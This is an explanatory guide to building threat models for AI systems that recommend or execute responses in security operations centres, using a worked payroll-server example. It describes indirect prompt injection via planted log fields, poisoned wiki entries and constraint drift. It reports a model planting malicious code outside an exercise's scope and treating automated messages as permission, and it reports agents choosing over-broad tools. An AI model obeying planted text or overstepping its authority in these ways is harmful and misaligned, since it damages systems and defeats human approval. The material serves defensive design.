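# Threat models for AI systems that recommend actions to security analysts

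## What an AI recommender does in a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts investigate alerts, most of which turn out to be harmless, and decide how to respond to the rest, for example by disconnecting a laptop or disabling an account. Over the past few years, many SOCs have given part of this work to AI systems, mainly large language models, which process and generate text. A recommender is an AI system that labels or summarises security incidents or proposes responses to them. Some recommenders can also carry out the response. A threat model for a recommender describes how its output could cause harm and what would have to happen first, so it has to start with the system's inputs, its outputs, and who acts on them.

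### From an alert to a decision

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert from the security operations centre (SOC) of a large university. A Windows computer on the campus network had opened an encrypted connection to a public website that tells visitors their internet address. The website is harmless, but password-stealing programs use such sites to report where a victim is, so a detection rule flagged the connection. Two of the researchers worked in this SOC as analysts for about fourteen months and built a language-model assistant for it, called the Companion.

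Telemetry is the logs, alerts and measurements that monitored systems send to the SOC. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects the telemetry, converts it to a common format and correlates it, so that an analyst can look up which machine contacted which address at 14:05. The alert then becomes a case. The university keeps its cases in a ticketing system. Other SOCs use security orchestration, automation and response software (SOAR), which manages the case and runs prepared response steps. Those steps follow a playbook, the organisation's written procedure for one kind of incident.

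*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides SOC work into detection, analysis and response, and describes analysts in tiers. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, do triage, which means deciding whether an alert is real and how urgent it is, and passing harder cases up. At the university, triage meant a chain of lookups. The analyst checked the outside address against reputation services, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, traced that machine through the network's address records, and found its owner in a device register. Copying values between browser tabs took most of the time, and the final judgement, which is when a response is chosen, took little. If the alert is real, the usual next step is containment, which stops an attack from spreading, for example by isolating a host (cutting a computer off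 from the network) or blocking an address.

The analyst closed this alert as benign. The Companion's draft had labelled it malicious because of how language models take in data.

### How the language model fits in

A language model's only input is a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and its context window is the maximum length of that sequence. Software around the model assembles the sequence, starting with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the system. The Companion's system prompt specified the investigation workflow, the order in which to try the tools, when to abandon a line of inquiry and the format of the report. Analysts could write their own versions. After the system prompt, the software adds the ticket, the log lines and anything else found during the investigation.

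The model receives all of this as plain text. Developers place special markers between the parts and train models to give the system prompt priority, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the priority is a learned tendency that nothing strictly enforces. A log line that contains an English sentence reaches the model in the same form as an instruction from the SOC.

The model made unsupported claims on two tickets although nobody was attacking it. The university's alert included a link to a page about a sample of password-stealing malware, as documentation for the detection rule. Nothing tied that sample to the campus computer. The Companion wrote in its draft that a search for matching processes on the computer had found none, but still named the malware as though it were there. On another ticket, the model made up a suspicious web address that fitted the pattern in the alert,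 and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

Two further mechanisms put text into the context window. One is retrieval, which supplies information the model did not learn in training. Software converts documents into lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. For each new case, it finds the closest matches and copies them into the window. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes a demonstration tool for a corporate SOC that was connected to three such document stores, which held public catalogues of software weaknesses, known vulnerabilities and attack techniques. A SOC could store its own past cases and its analysts' conclusions in the same way, but few seem to do so yet. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17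 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Almost all brought up retrieval, but only one mentioned using it in practice.

The other mechanism is the tool call. The model generates a request in an agreed format, such as to look up an address or search the SIEM for a host. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the context window. This repeats until the model writes a report. The Companion could call only a fixed set of read-only functions, so when a run went wrong, the result was a wasted investigation. If the same model had a function that isolates a host, the confusion over the reference link could take a student's computer off the network.

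### Label, summary, action

A recommender's output can contain a verdict such as "benign" or "malicious", a summary of the evidence, and a recommended action. It makes sense to separate these in a threat model because analysts treat them differently. Banstola and colleagues compared the Companion's drafts with analysts' final reports on 108 tickets in the spring and summer of 2026. Analysts kept at least part of the text on 91% of the tickets, the verdict on 67% and the recommended action on 69%.

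The 69% includes 38 drafts with a benign verdict, which recommended no action for analysts to delete. In the other 70, with a verdict of uncertain or malicious, analysts deleted the recommended action 34 times, or almost half. They usually kept the investigation and cut the last few sentences. Local knowledge explains part of the disagreement. Of the 26 alerts that the Companion rated uncertain and analysts closed as benign, 15 came from a single rule about a tunnelling service. Students setting up tunnels is ordinary on a university network, but the Companion had no tool for finding that out.

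These percentages measure acceptance rather than accuracy. The analysts could see the draft when they reached their verdicts, they chose which tickets to give to the Companion, and three people handled 100 of the 108.

Some systems only propose a response, which a person then carries out or declines, while others execute it themselves. Full autonomy looks rare in what practitioners write about their work. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from cybersecurity forums on Reddit and found five that described it. In one of these, a self-identified chief information security officer described a system that isolates machines and disables suspicious accounts by itself.

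The line between proposing and executing is blurry, though. Another poster's team lets a model assess its noisy, low-impact alerts and sends only the outliers to a person. The model doesn't disconnect anything, but nobody looks again at an alert it has labelled unremarkable, so in practice the label is a decision to dismiss the alert.

### A deployed recommender: Copilot Guided Response

Microsoft launched Copilot Guided Response in April 2024 inside Defender XDR, its product for detecting and responding to attacks across laptops, email and cloud services. According to Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, the system produces three kinds of recommendation for an incident, meaning a group of related alerts:

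- a grade, which is true positive (a real threat), false positive, or benign positive (activity that is informational only)
- up to five similar incidents from the same organisation's last 180 days
- a containment action: contain a user, isolate a machine or stop a virtual machine

Guided Response, as described, does not use a language model. Its grades and actions come from random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The trees work on numbers and categories that software computes from the alerts, so an instruction hidden in a log line would have no effect on the model, although false evidence could still change the numbers. The neighbouring Copilot functions do use language models, so one product can contain components with quite different weaknesses. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) describes how these functions condense an incident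 into a readable summary, help to interpret malicious scripts, and turn plain-language requests into log queries.

The accuracy figures come from Microsoft. Precision is the share of a model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases it should have found that it found. On held-out incidents from twelve regions, the triage model reached 87% precision and 86% recall, averaged over the grades. In live use, the system shows a grade only if its confidence is high enough for it to be right about 90% of the time, and it covers 41% of incidents this way. The paper's introduction calls the 41% "recall", which makes the model look worse than it is. For containment actions, the paper reports 99% precision and 62% coverage. A recommendation counts as correct here if it matched what customers' own analysts had recorded.

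One table in the paper compares predicted and actual grades for 9,160 incidents in one region. The model graded 220 of the 1,149 true positives as harmless, or 19%. Freitas and Gharib call such downgrading rare, at 2.4%, but their figure divides the 220 by all 9,160 incidents. A SOC that wants to know how many attacks it would miss needs the 19% figure, though the confidence filter probably holds back some of these errors in live use.

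The 99% for actions also sounds stronger than it is. The developers trained and tested that model on alerts that analysts had already acted on, so the test showed that the model could pick the same action as the analyst, but much less about whether it could tell when to act at all. Freitas and Gharib themselves say that full automation would need about 99% confidence to avoid disabling critical equipment by mistake, and that this requirement often makes full automation impractical.

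### How widely SOCs use recommenders

Reliable figures for the share of SOCs that have adopted these tools are hard to find. The best available evidence is the Reddit study, in which 373 posts dealt with adoption. Of these, 200 (53.6%) reported active use, 123 described curiosity or evaluation, and 50 reported no use. In the eleven months to September 2024, 27% reported active use, compared with 58% in the following eleven months, though the earlier figure rests on only 26 posts.

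Reddit posters talked most about triage and incident response, but of the posts about actual use, 28% concerned scripts and log queries, 26% reports and documentation, 18% triage and response, and 6% threat analysis. People seem to first adopt AI for work they can easily check. Nath and colleagues counted posts and could not verify who wrote them, and Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than their colleagues. The data end in September 2025.

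Thurner and colleagues found much the same in interviews that ran into 2026, for which they chose people who already had experience with language models. Models were in production use for writing reports, but interviewees only imagined using them to detect anomalies in raw logs. One analyst who had tried them for triage found them too generic for customers' systems. One exception was the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, who had already automated parts of incident response, including the triage of alerts about one account logging in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

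Vendor figures are consistent with this but less well supported. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 39% of respondents had AI in full production across tasks such as incident response and threat hunting. Dropzone AI sells automated alert investigation, and the article gives no sample size.

### Three classes of risk

Harmful action with too little review means that a recommender proposes or executes a response that damages the organisation, and nobody who would recognise the mistake checks it in time. This can happen without an attacker. One manager whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed had a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, since large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. If that model had been able to isolate hosts, or if a tired analyst had approved its suggestion, the backup server would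 have gone offline. Over-reliance on AI advice was the interviewees' chief worry. Besides interrupting business, isolating a host prematurely can compromise forensic evidence, according to *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of response plans from language models.

An attacker can manipulate an AI recommender by planting text in the data it reads. Outsiders write much of the data in a SOC, including email subjects, file names and the usernames in failed logins. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the text sits in data that the model reads. For example, an intruder might attempt a login with a username that tells the reader to close the alert as harmless. The SIEM records the attempt, and the username enters the model's context window with the rest of the log. False evidence is planted data that misleads the model about the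 facts without giving it instructions, as when an intruder names a malicious program after the company's backup software. Thurner and colleagues had left prompt injection off the list of risks they put to interviewees, but the interviewees kept raising it themselves.

Constraint drift is a recommender's gradual departure from rules it was given and at first followed. Suppose a playbook requires a manager's approval before anyone disables an executive's account. In its first weeks, the recommender includes the approval step in every plan. Months later, after it has stored cases in which hurried analysts skipped that step, it begins to leave the step out. A recommender can therefore pass every check at launch and fail the same checks six months later. This too can happen without an attacker. Drift differs from plain disobedience, which can be present from the first day. For example, *SOCpilot*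 found that putting the policy text into the prompt did not produce stable compliance across models from different providers.

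## Drawing the threat model step by step

Drawing up a threat model for a recommender takes seven steps:

1. Draw the path of the data, from the monitored systems to the response.
2. For every field, note who can write it.
3. Mark the boundaries where trust changes.
4. List what needs protection.
5. State what the attacker can and cannot do.
6. List the failures that need no attacker.
7. Rank the threats and give each one an owner.

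The steps draw on *AI Security Overview*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, and on Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*. Noting who or what wrote each field adapts the steps to SOC data, where the same record can contain both a value typed by a stranger and one measured by the server.

An invented company illustrates the steps. Its payroll server also hosts a web portal where employees look up their payslips. At 02:40 on the night before payday, a payroll administrator's account logs in to the server with the correct password from a foreign address it has never used. The administrator might be on holiday, or someone might have stolen her password. A rule in the SIEM raises an alert, and the company's recommender, a language model hosted by an outside supplier, writes a verdict, a summary and a proposed action into the SOAR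 case. It can propose four actions: collecting evidence (copying the server's memory and disk), isolating the host, disabling the account, or restoring the server from backup. The night-shift analyst approves or rejects the proposal, and the SOAR runs it if approved.

### Who can write each field

The data starts in the portal's logs and the server's operating system logs. A small program on the server forwards them to the SIEM, which adds a note from the company's device register marking the server as critical. The recommender's software then builds the prompt from the system prompt, the alert, the log lines, the playbook, a few similar past cases and a wiki page about remote access. The model's answer goes into the SOAR case, and from there an approved action goes back to the server.

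Microsoft advises drawing the system as it really runs, because design documents tend to show a simplified version. This company's design document might well leave out the wiki page, which an engineer connected last month.

| Field in the prompt | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Username in a failed login | Anyone who can reach the portal |
| Username in a successful login | Nobody freely: it has to match an existing account |
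| Client name (what the browser reports about itself) | Anyone who can reach the portal |
| Source address | The sender, but only by choosing among addresses they can use |
| Time and result of the login | The server, or an intruder with administrator rights on it |
| Alert title and severity | The engineers who write detection rules |
| Past cases | Analysts, plus whoever wrote the text they pasted in |
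| Wiki page on remote access | Every employee with edit rights |
| Playbook and system prompt | The SOC's managers and engineers |

The row on past cases is probably the most useful. An analyst who documents an attack properly will copy the attacker's text into the case, but a hasty diagram would show past cases as trusted because analysts wrote them. Raw log lines have a similar problem. If the prompt contains both the raw line and the separate fields, cleaning up the username field achieves little, because the same username is still in the raw line.

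### Where trust changes

A trust boundary is where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) draws such boundaries for a recommender that can trigger responses on company machines. It separates the monitored host, the SIEM's manager, a filter in front of the model, the model's provider and the component that carries out responses. It calls the provider "semi-trusted", meaning that the provider should not see unredacted personal data or network details, and that nothing should execute its output word for word.

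The payroll company needs the same boundaries, plus one inside its own software. A username is harmless as a string in a SIEM column, but not once the recommender's software has copied it into the prompt next to the SOC's instructions. Microsoft therefore treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary. OWASP also places a boundary at each stage of retrieval, from collecting the documents to generating the answer. At the payroll company, different people edit the wiki and run the index, and neither group necessarily knows that its work ends up in a prompt.

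When examining the model's outputs, it helps to treat the model itself as a possible attacker, as *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) proposes. This means assuming, for every arrow that leaves the model, that an intruder chose the text. At the payroll company, the intruder could then have the case labelled benign, or propose taking the server offline on payday and hope that a tired analyst agrees. The intruder could not run any action outside the four kinds that the SOAR has. Checking each arrow by hand works for a model with four actions and a few lookups. But *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) points out that a model with general tools, such as a command line, selects at run time which boundaries to cross, so nobody can list all the crossings in advance.

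### What needs protection

For a recommender, four things need protection: correct decisions, forensic evidence, system availability, and confidential log content. The actions in the payroll case threaten them in different ways.

Isolating the server protects the data on it but also stops the salary run. Disabling the account locks out an intruder, but if there is no intruder, it locks out the one person who can release the payments. Restoring from backup too early is the worst of the four actions, because it overwrites the disk that holds the traces of the intrusion. It might not even remove the intruder, if the backup dates from after the break-in. Collecting evidence creates a copy of every employee's salary, which somebody has to store safely. The logs are also confidential, because people sometimes type their password into the username field by mistake and the portal records it.

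Microsoft suggests using this step to settle what the system should never do. The payroll company could forbid restoring the server before the disk is copied. Such a rule is simple enough for a policy verifier, which is ordinary software that checks proposed steps against written rules.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The diagram stays the same for every attacker, but the list of realistic threats depends on what is assumed about the attacker. All the profiles below should assume that the attacker knows a language model is in use. *SecureCAI* (2026), a study of assistants for security work, makes this assumption, which seems sensible because vendors advertise these products openly.

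*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) studies an outsider who can only send traffic to public services. This attacker has no credentials, no access to the internal network and no way to change a record after the SIEM has stored it, and does not know the wording of the prompt. The attacker can plant text in the client name, the web address requested, the body of a request, domain-name queries, attempted usernames and the raw message. In the paper's tests, planted text changed the model's output in 0% to 96% of attempts, depending on the text's wording, the task and the defence. At the payroll company, the outsider could send a few hundred failed logins whose usernames claim that the SOC is testing the portal tonight, but could not edit the wiki or delete the record of the 02:40 login. An intruder who has the administrator's password no longer fits this profile, but could have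 planted the text beforehand.

Suppose the intruder then gains administrator rights on the payroll server. Koutidis and colleagues' threat model covers this case, in which an attacker controls at least one log source. It lists three goals for the attacker: to make the AI model obey text in a log line, to make it recommend action against a harmless machine, and to leak log content through its reply. On the payroll server, the intruder can now invent whole events. Forged lines could make the file server look like the origin of the attack, and the recommender would propose isolating it. A filter that looks for instructions would find nothing, since the lines contain none. The best check on this false evidence is a record the intruder cannot write, such as the network equipment's own logs.

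Koutidis and colleagues assume that the SIEM's manager, the model and the operator's workstation are intact. The payroll company should verify this assumption before relying on it. If the intruder's new rights extend to the directory that analysts use to sign in to the SOAR, the intruder might also be able to approve the proposals.

An insider with access to the knowledge base can influence the recommender without putting anything in the logs. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) lists tickets, chat messages, wiki pages and retrieval stores among the places where an attacker can influence a model that helps run networks. An employee of the payroll company could add a line to the wiki page saying that the outside accountants often log in at night from abroad, which might once have been true. The recommender would then read this line with every similar alert until somebody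 removed it. Protecting the log fields would not prevent this.

The supplier may cause trouble unintentionally. If it replaces the hosted model with a newer version, the recommender may stop proposing a copy of the disk before a restore, even though the company has changed nothing. OWASP warns that a change to the model, the prompt, a retrieval source, a tool, a policy or a threshold can invalidate earlier test results, and recommends versioning these parts together and retesting after each change. Koutidis and colleagues ran their model locally and recorded its exact version, which guards against silent replacement. A customer of a hosted service needs a contract that requires notice of changes. OWASP also lists deliberate tampering with a supplied model, which the payroll company could hardly detect by itself.

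### Failures that need no attacker

OWASP's guide covers only manipulation by attackers and excludes ordinary mistakes, so a team that relied on it alone would miss some of the more likely problems.

Koutidis and colleagues found two of them in a live test. They sent 54 simulated alerts through their system, which ran a mid-sized open model and could not act without manual approval. For password guessing, all 36 of the model's proposals were to block the right address. Another fourteen alerts concerned abuse of a valid account, as in the payroll situation, and nobody was trying to manipulate the model. It made four proposals for these alerts, all to block the address the login came from, and never proposed disabling the account. Koutidis and colleagues think it drifted towards the most prominent field in the log. They consider the failure contained because blocking an address was on the closed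 action list, the fixed set of actions from which the model had to choose. The block would have damaged nothing, but the intruder would still have had a working password and could have come back from another address.

In the other failure, fourteen alerts about a reverse shell (a connection that gives an intruder a command line) led to a single proposal, to stop a process. That was the right kind of action, but the model took the target from the wrong field. Koutidis and colleagues say the software that checks such values would have refused to send the command. Fourteen alerts per scenario are too few to estimate an error rate, but enough to put both failures on the list.

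Microsoft adds human failures: people overestimate the system, use its output for purposes it was not built for, or accept wrong answers because the design makes mistakes hard to spot. After seeing the recommender correctly judge forty foreign logins, all by employees on holiday, the payroll company's night analyst may approve the forty-first verdict without opening the log. A few weeks later, an auditor might treat the recommender's summary as the official record of the incident, though it wasn't designed for that.

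### Ranking the threats and naming owners

The step before ranking is to remove threats that cannot happen. OWASP's example is a model that could follow planted instructions but has no way to send data to an attacker. If leaked data is the only concern, that threat is theoretical. Ruling it out in a SOC takes care, because ordinary lookups can send data out. If the payroll recommender can check web addresses with an outside reputation service, each lookup sends the address out of the company, and a planted instruction could try to put log content into that address.

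OWASP then suggests a heat map that combines likelihood and severity. Microsoft disagrees with multiplying the two, because doing so makes severe but unlikely risks look negligible. In a service with very many users, something that happens once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day. Microsoft would set the priority by impact and choose the kind of response by likelihood, with manual review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones.

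A single SOC doesn't have millions of interactions, so Microsoft's arithmetic doesn't apply to it directly. The conclusion still seems right, because likelihood means little when an attacker chooses when to act. Someone who finds wording that works once in a thousand attempts can send it a thousand times. OWASP's likelihood factors, which include access, motive and the risk of getting caught, are more useful for comparing threats with a similar impact. An outsider can plant text in the portal's logs almost anonymously, but an insider who edits the wiki leaves their name in the page history.

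Each threat also needs an owner who can address it. OWASP places responsibility by default on the organisation that builds and deploys the system, and recommends a written division of duties wherever a supplier hosts part of it. If the supplier won't explain how it handles a risk, the organisation can accept the risk, add its own protection or find another supplier.

The register for the payroll company could look like this, with the gravest threats at the top:

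| Threat | Entry point | Consequence | Existing check | Remaining gap | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore before evidence | None needed: the model skips a step | Traces of the intrusion are gone for good | The playbook requires a disk copy first; an analyst approves | The SOAR runs a restore even if no copy exists | Incident manager |
| Planted instructions | Username or client name sent to the portal | A real intrusion gets a benign verdict | An analyst reads the summary | The summary can leave out the very login that matters | Recommender's engineers |
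| Forged log events | Administrator rights on the payroll server | The SOC isolates the wrong machine | Network equipment keeps separate logs | Nobody has to compare them before approving | Detection engineers |
| False entry in the knowledge base | Wiki page on remote access | Similar logins pass as benign for months | The wiki keeps a page history | Nobody reviews edits, and the case does not show which page the model used | Wiki's owner |
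| Isolation on payday | None needed, or planted data | Salaries arrive late | The device register marks the server as critical | The register does not contain the pay calendar | Head of payroll |
| Permitted but insufficient action | None needed | The SOC isolates the server, and the stolen account still works on other machines | The SOAR allows only four actions | A list of permitted actions cannot tell which one fits | Shift lead |
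| Safeguards that fade | New model version, or stored cases in which analysts skipped a step | The recommender stops proposing steps it used to include | The company tested the recommender before launch | Nobody repeats the tests | Supplier manager |
| Leak of log content | The prompt, which goes to the supplier | Passwords and staff data leave the company | The contract forbids the supplier to store prompts | The software does not remove passwords typed into the wrong field | Data protection officer |

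Threats in different rows can also combine. Leath and Huang built a tool that scans a program's code for threats and traces how they connect. In a sample agent with five tools, it found nine threats. Four were of medium severity and looked minor individually, but together they meant that nothing checked the data between the user and the database. Leath and Huang are describing their own product, and nobody else has confirmed the results. Threats could combine in the same way at the payroll company. A planted username leads to a benign verdict, the analyst closes the case, the case goes into the store of past cases, and the recommender retrieves it the next time somebody logs in from abroad.

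Leath and Huang also have the tool compare the threats before and after every code change, because a threat model goes out of date as soon as a developer adds a tool or edits the prompt. This comparison would miss a wiki edit or a new version of a hosted model, since neither changes any code at the payroll company. Both should prompt a review of the register.

### What the standard frameworks contribute

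STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action when no record proves it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team goes through all six for each component or connection in the diagram. In the payroll case, this quickly turns up the stolen login, the forged logs and the leak to the supplier. Leath and Huang find STRIDE good at describing what can go wrong at one boundary but weak on threats that arise from planning, tool use and memory across several boundaries. It also has no natural category for a recommender that simply makes a mistake.

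OWASP publishes several lists of ten major risks, and it matters which one a team uses. The oldest covers web applications, another covers language models, and a 2026 edition covers agents, meaning models that can act. According to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the list for agents includes the hijacking of an agent's goal, the poisoning of its memory and context, and the exploitation of people's trust in it. These correspond to the planted username, the false wiki entry and the analyst who approves without looking. The lists help a team check its register for obvious gaps. OWASP says its language model list is deliberately incomplete, and refers readers who want to analyse a particular system to the decision tree in its longer guide.

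MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that intruders use against ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS, its counterpart for attacks on AI. ATLAS helps put the steps of an attack in order. MITRE (2026) used it to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on. In the payroll case, the planted username and the false wiki entry both have to pass through prompt assembly, so that is a good place for a check. Zenity, a security vendor, says it helped add 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents to ATLAS, including poisoning an agent's context. ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so it is of little use for analysing a restore that comes too early by mistake.

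The Secure Controls Framework is a catalogue of safeguards, with 1,534 controls in its 2026.2 version. Its section on AI, *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomous Technologies (AAT)*, explicitly covers unintended outcomes as well as security failures, so it includes mistakes that involve no attacker. One control calls for sorting AI agents into classes by intended use, autonomy, access and potential impact. An agent's class determines the approval, testing, monitoring and oversight it needs. This helps a team fill in the register's column of checks, but the team still has to work out how an attack on its payroll server would proceed.

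### The SEUXDR case study

Clone Systems, a small security company in Cyprus, makes SEUXDR, a SIEM with a language model that reads alerts and selects responses. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how six of the company's engineers began preparing the product for the Act in October 2025. The Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 2026, and the main requirements apply from December 2027.

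The team divided SEUXDR into four components: the dashboard, the SIEM manager, the AI analyst and the programs on customers' machines. It applied STRIDE to the data flows of the dashboard and manager, OWASP's web Top 10 to the web interfaces, and ATT&CK to the programs on customers' machines and the response channel. By the team's account, none of these methods covered the threats specific to the AI analyst, so it took those from the Secure Controls Framework. They were unsafe autonomous actions, model drift, escalation of privileged actions and prompt manipulation.

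This is weaker evidence against the standard methods than it first appears. The team used OWASP's list for websites rather than the one for language models, and ATT&CK rather than ATLAS, so it's unsurprising that prompt manipulation was missing. STRIDE's elevation of privilege category arguably covers the escalation of privileged actions, too. The case does support the claim that a security team using its usual tools will overlook the AI component. It also supports using sources beyond catalogues of attacks to identify drift and unsafe actions that occur without an attacker.

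The team then tied each group of threats to one of the essential requirements in Annex I of the Act. Broken logins on the dashboard fall under protection from unauthorised access, and tampered logs fall under data integrity. For the AI analyst's threats, the team chose the duty to minimise negative impact, along with the manufacturer's general duties in Article 13. A payroll server wrongly taken offline would fit there, but a real intrusion that the AI analyst judges benign fits less well.

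The resulting register links each risk to controls, policies, a duty under the Act and evidence. For unsafe behaviour by the AI analyst, which the team rated critical, the controls include approval for privileged actions and a record of changes to playbooks. The evidence is logs of the AI's decisions, records of human approval, a report on a test of the kill switch and a playbook for undoing actions. Only four of the 30 risks concerned AI and autonomous operation, but they needed 14 of the 65 controls, as many as any other area. Most of the gaps the team found were in the paperwork, such as a working control with no approved policy.

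Koutidis and colleagues state that such a mapping shows preparation but does not prove conformity. No outside auditor had reviewed the mapping, and the study did not test whether the controls stop the threats. The team also placed customers' log sources and operating systems outside the product's boundary, which is reasonable for a manufacturer. But planted usernames and forged events enter through those log sources, so a company that bought SEUXDR would still have to go through its own payroll logs field by field.

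## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

In the payroll company's register, the night analyst is the main check on the two most serious threats, restoring too early and a real intrusion that the recommender labels benign. The company has to decide for each action whether to require an approval gate, a rule that the SOAR may carry out the action only after a named person has approved it. Gating every action would slow the response to a real attack and leave the analyst approving dozens of trivial steps a night. With no gates, a mistake by the model would reach the server directly.

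### Four levels of authority

| Level | What happens once the recommender has chosen an action |
|---|---|
| Propose only | The analyst carries out the action by hand, or doesn't |
| Act after approval | The SOAR holds the action until a named person approves it |
| Act unless stopped | The SOAR announces the action, waits for a set time and runs it unless somebody objects |
| Act and report | The SOAR runs the action at once and records it for later review |

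Each action has its own level, so the payroll company could let its recommender copy a disk without approval but only propose a restore.

Aaron Bugal, a field chief information security officer at the security vendor Sophos, uses a coarser division in an interview with PCQuest. A human in the loop approves the action directly, while a human on the loop supervises automation and can interrupt it. How well this supervision works depends on staffing. A ten-minute window for objections gives real control at noon, but at 02:40, when the only analyst is on the phone, "act unless stopped" is the same as "act and report". Having the system only propose actions also has a small advantage, because an analyst who has to type the server's name may notice that it is the wrong one, which is easier to miss when clicking a button.

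The company should enforce whichever level it chooses through the model's permissions, not the prompt. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the software company Dariel, told IT-Online that a model will probably follow an instruction not to disable privileged accounts without approval. But if the rule really matters, he says, the model should not have permission to disable those accounts unless the workflow has a built-in approval step.

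### What decides the level

The most important considerations are whether the SOC can undo the action, how many systems it affects, how much harm a delay would cause, and whether the action destroys evidence. Slankamenac would also treat changes to access permissions with more caution.

Reversibility is easy to overestimate. The SOC can reconnect the payroll server in a minute, but if the server was offline during the salary run, the salaries will still be late. The number of systems an action changes can also be a poor guide to its impact. Blocking one address at the company's firewall takes a single command, but it may cut off a whole supplier whose staff share that address.

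For the payroll company, the levels might look like this:

| Action | Can the SOC undo it? | Who or what it affects | Cost of waiting | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the server's memory and disk | Nothing to undo, though the copy needs safe storage | One server | Traces in memory may disappear | Preserves it | Act and report |
| Isolate an ordinary laptop | Yes, within minutes | One employee | High if malware is spreading | May interrupt a connection worth watching | Act and report, up to a few per hour |
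| Disable the payroll administrator's account | Yes, but a missed payday stays missed | Every system she uses | The intruder keeps working | Little effect | Act after approval |
| Isolate the payroll server | Yes, with the same problem | The whole workforce | High if data is leaving | May interrupt a connection worth watching | Act after approval |
| Restore the server from backup | No | One server | Low once the server is isolated | Destroys it | Propose only |

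The restore is the easiest row to decide, because waiting does little harm and a mistake is permanent. The administrator's account is harder. Bugal suggests starting with a smaller precaution that the SOC can reverse, such as preventing a user from opening further sessions while analysts investigate. The company could block new foreign logins to the account, which would stop the intruder from logging in again from abroad and still let the administrator release the salaries from her desk in the morning.

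### Failures that need no attacker

A recommender can be right that an attack is under way and still act on the wrong machine. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which AI agents staffed a SOC. The lead agent contained one of two VPN gateways. The analyst agent objected because its process records pointed to the other one. The lead refused to change the target and told the analyst to file the conflict in its own record, so the wrong decision stood. One case can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a second opinion is of little use if the objector has no power to stop the action.

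The action can also be wrong even when the target is right, as when the model in the earlier live test responded to the abuse of a valid account by proposing to block an address. Often the wrong action is broader than necessary. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, report from an earlier study that even strong models regularly choose tools with more authority than the task needs, without being attacked. The models stayed within the necessary authority throughout on fewer than 15% of requests. This happens because narrow tools tend to require more details. In a SOC, ending one session might need a session number, whereas disabling the account needs only a username, so a model that lacks the number may choose to disable the account.

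Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot solve this, because the authority the user granted does not appear in the text the model reads. That conclusion is too strong, since an organisation can write the limits into the prompt, but models don't reliably follow written limits. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the OpenAI model carried out for the UK AI Security Institute in September. In 29% of simulated cybersecurity exercises, GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in open-source projects outside the exercise's scope, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In the ten scenarios that provoked this most, adding a line that declared everything unlisted out of scope reduced the behaviour from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In 44% of the runs without that line, the model treated an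 automated message to proceed as permission.

The test setting was very different from a SOC. The model had offensive tasks that earlier attempts had failed to complete, general tools and what looked like internet access. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and other language models simulated the results of every tool call. A recommender that can only choose among four containment actions cannot write code for somebody else's project. Changing supplier might not help, though, because *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that most of the models it tested sometimes carried out such attacks. The detail about permission is the most useful for a SOC, because if a SOAR answers an unattended approval request with an automatic "continue", the model may treat that as consent. The gate should therefore check for a record of approval by a named person.

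Some failures come from taking the right actions in the wrong order. Suppose the payroll administrator's laptop is infected and the recommender resets her password before isolating the laptop. She types the new password on the infected laptop, and the intruder captures it. An analyst who approved the two actions one at a time might well have seen nothing wrong with either.

Repetition makes all of these worse. An analyst who misreads an alert isolates one machine and will probably hear from its owner, whereas a recommender that makes the same mistake isolates every machine that produces the alert within seconds, because its input is the same each time. The university's assistant rated 15 harmless alerts from a single rule as uncertain. If it had been able to isolate machines on such alerts, that one gap in its knowledge could have disconnected up to 15 machines. A cap on actions per hour,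 after which the SOAR stops and calls a person, limits this damage even if nobody knows the cause in advance.

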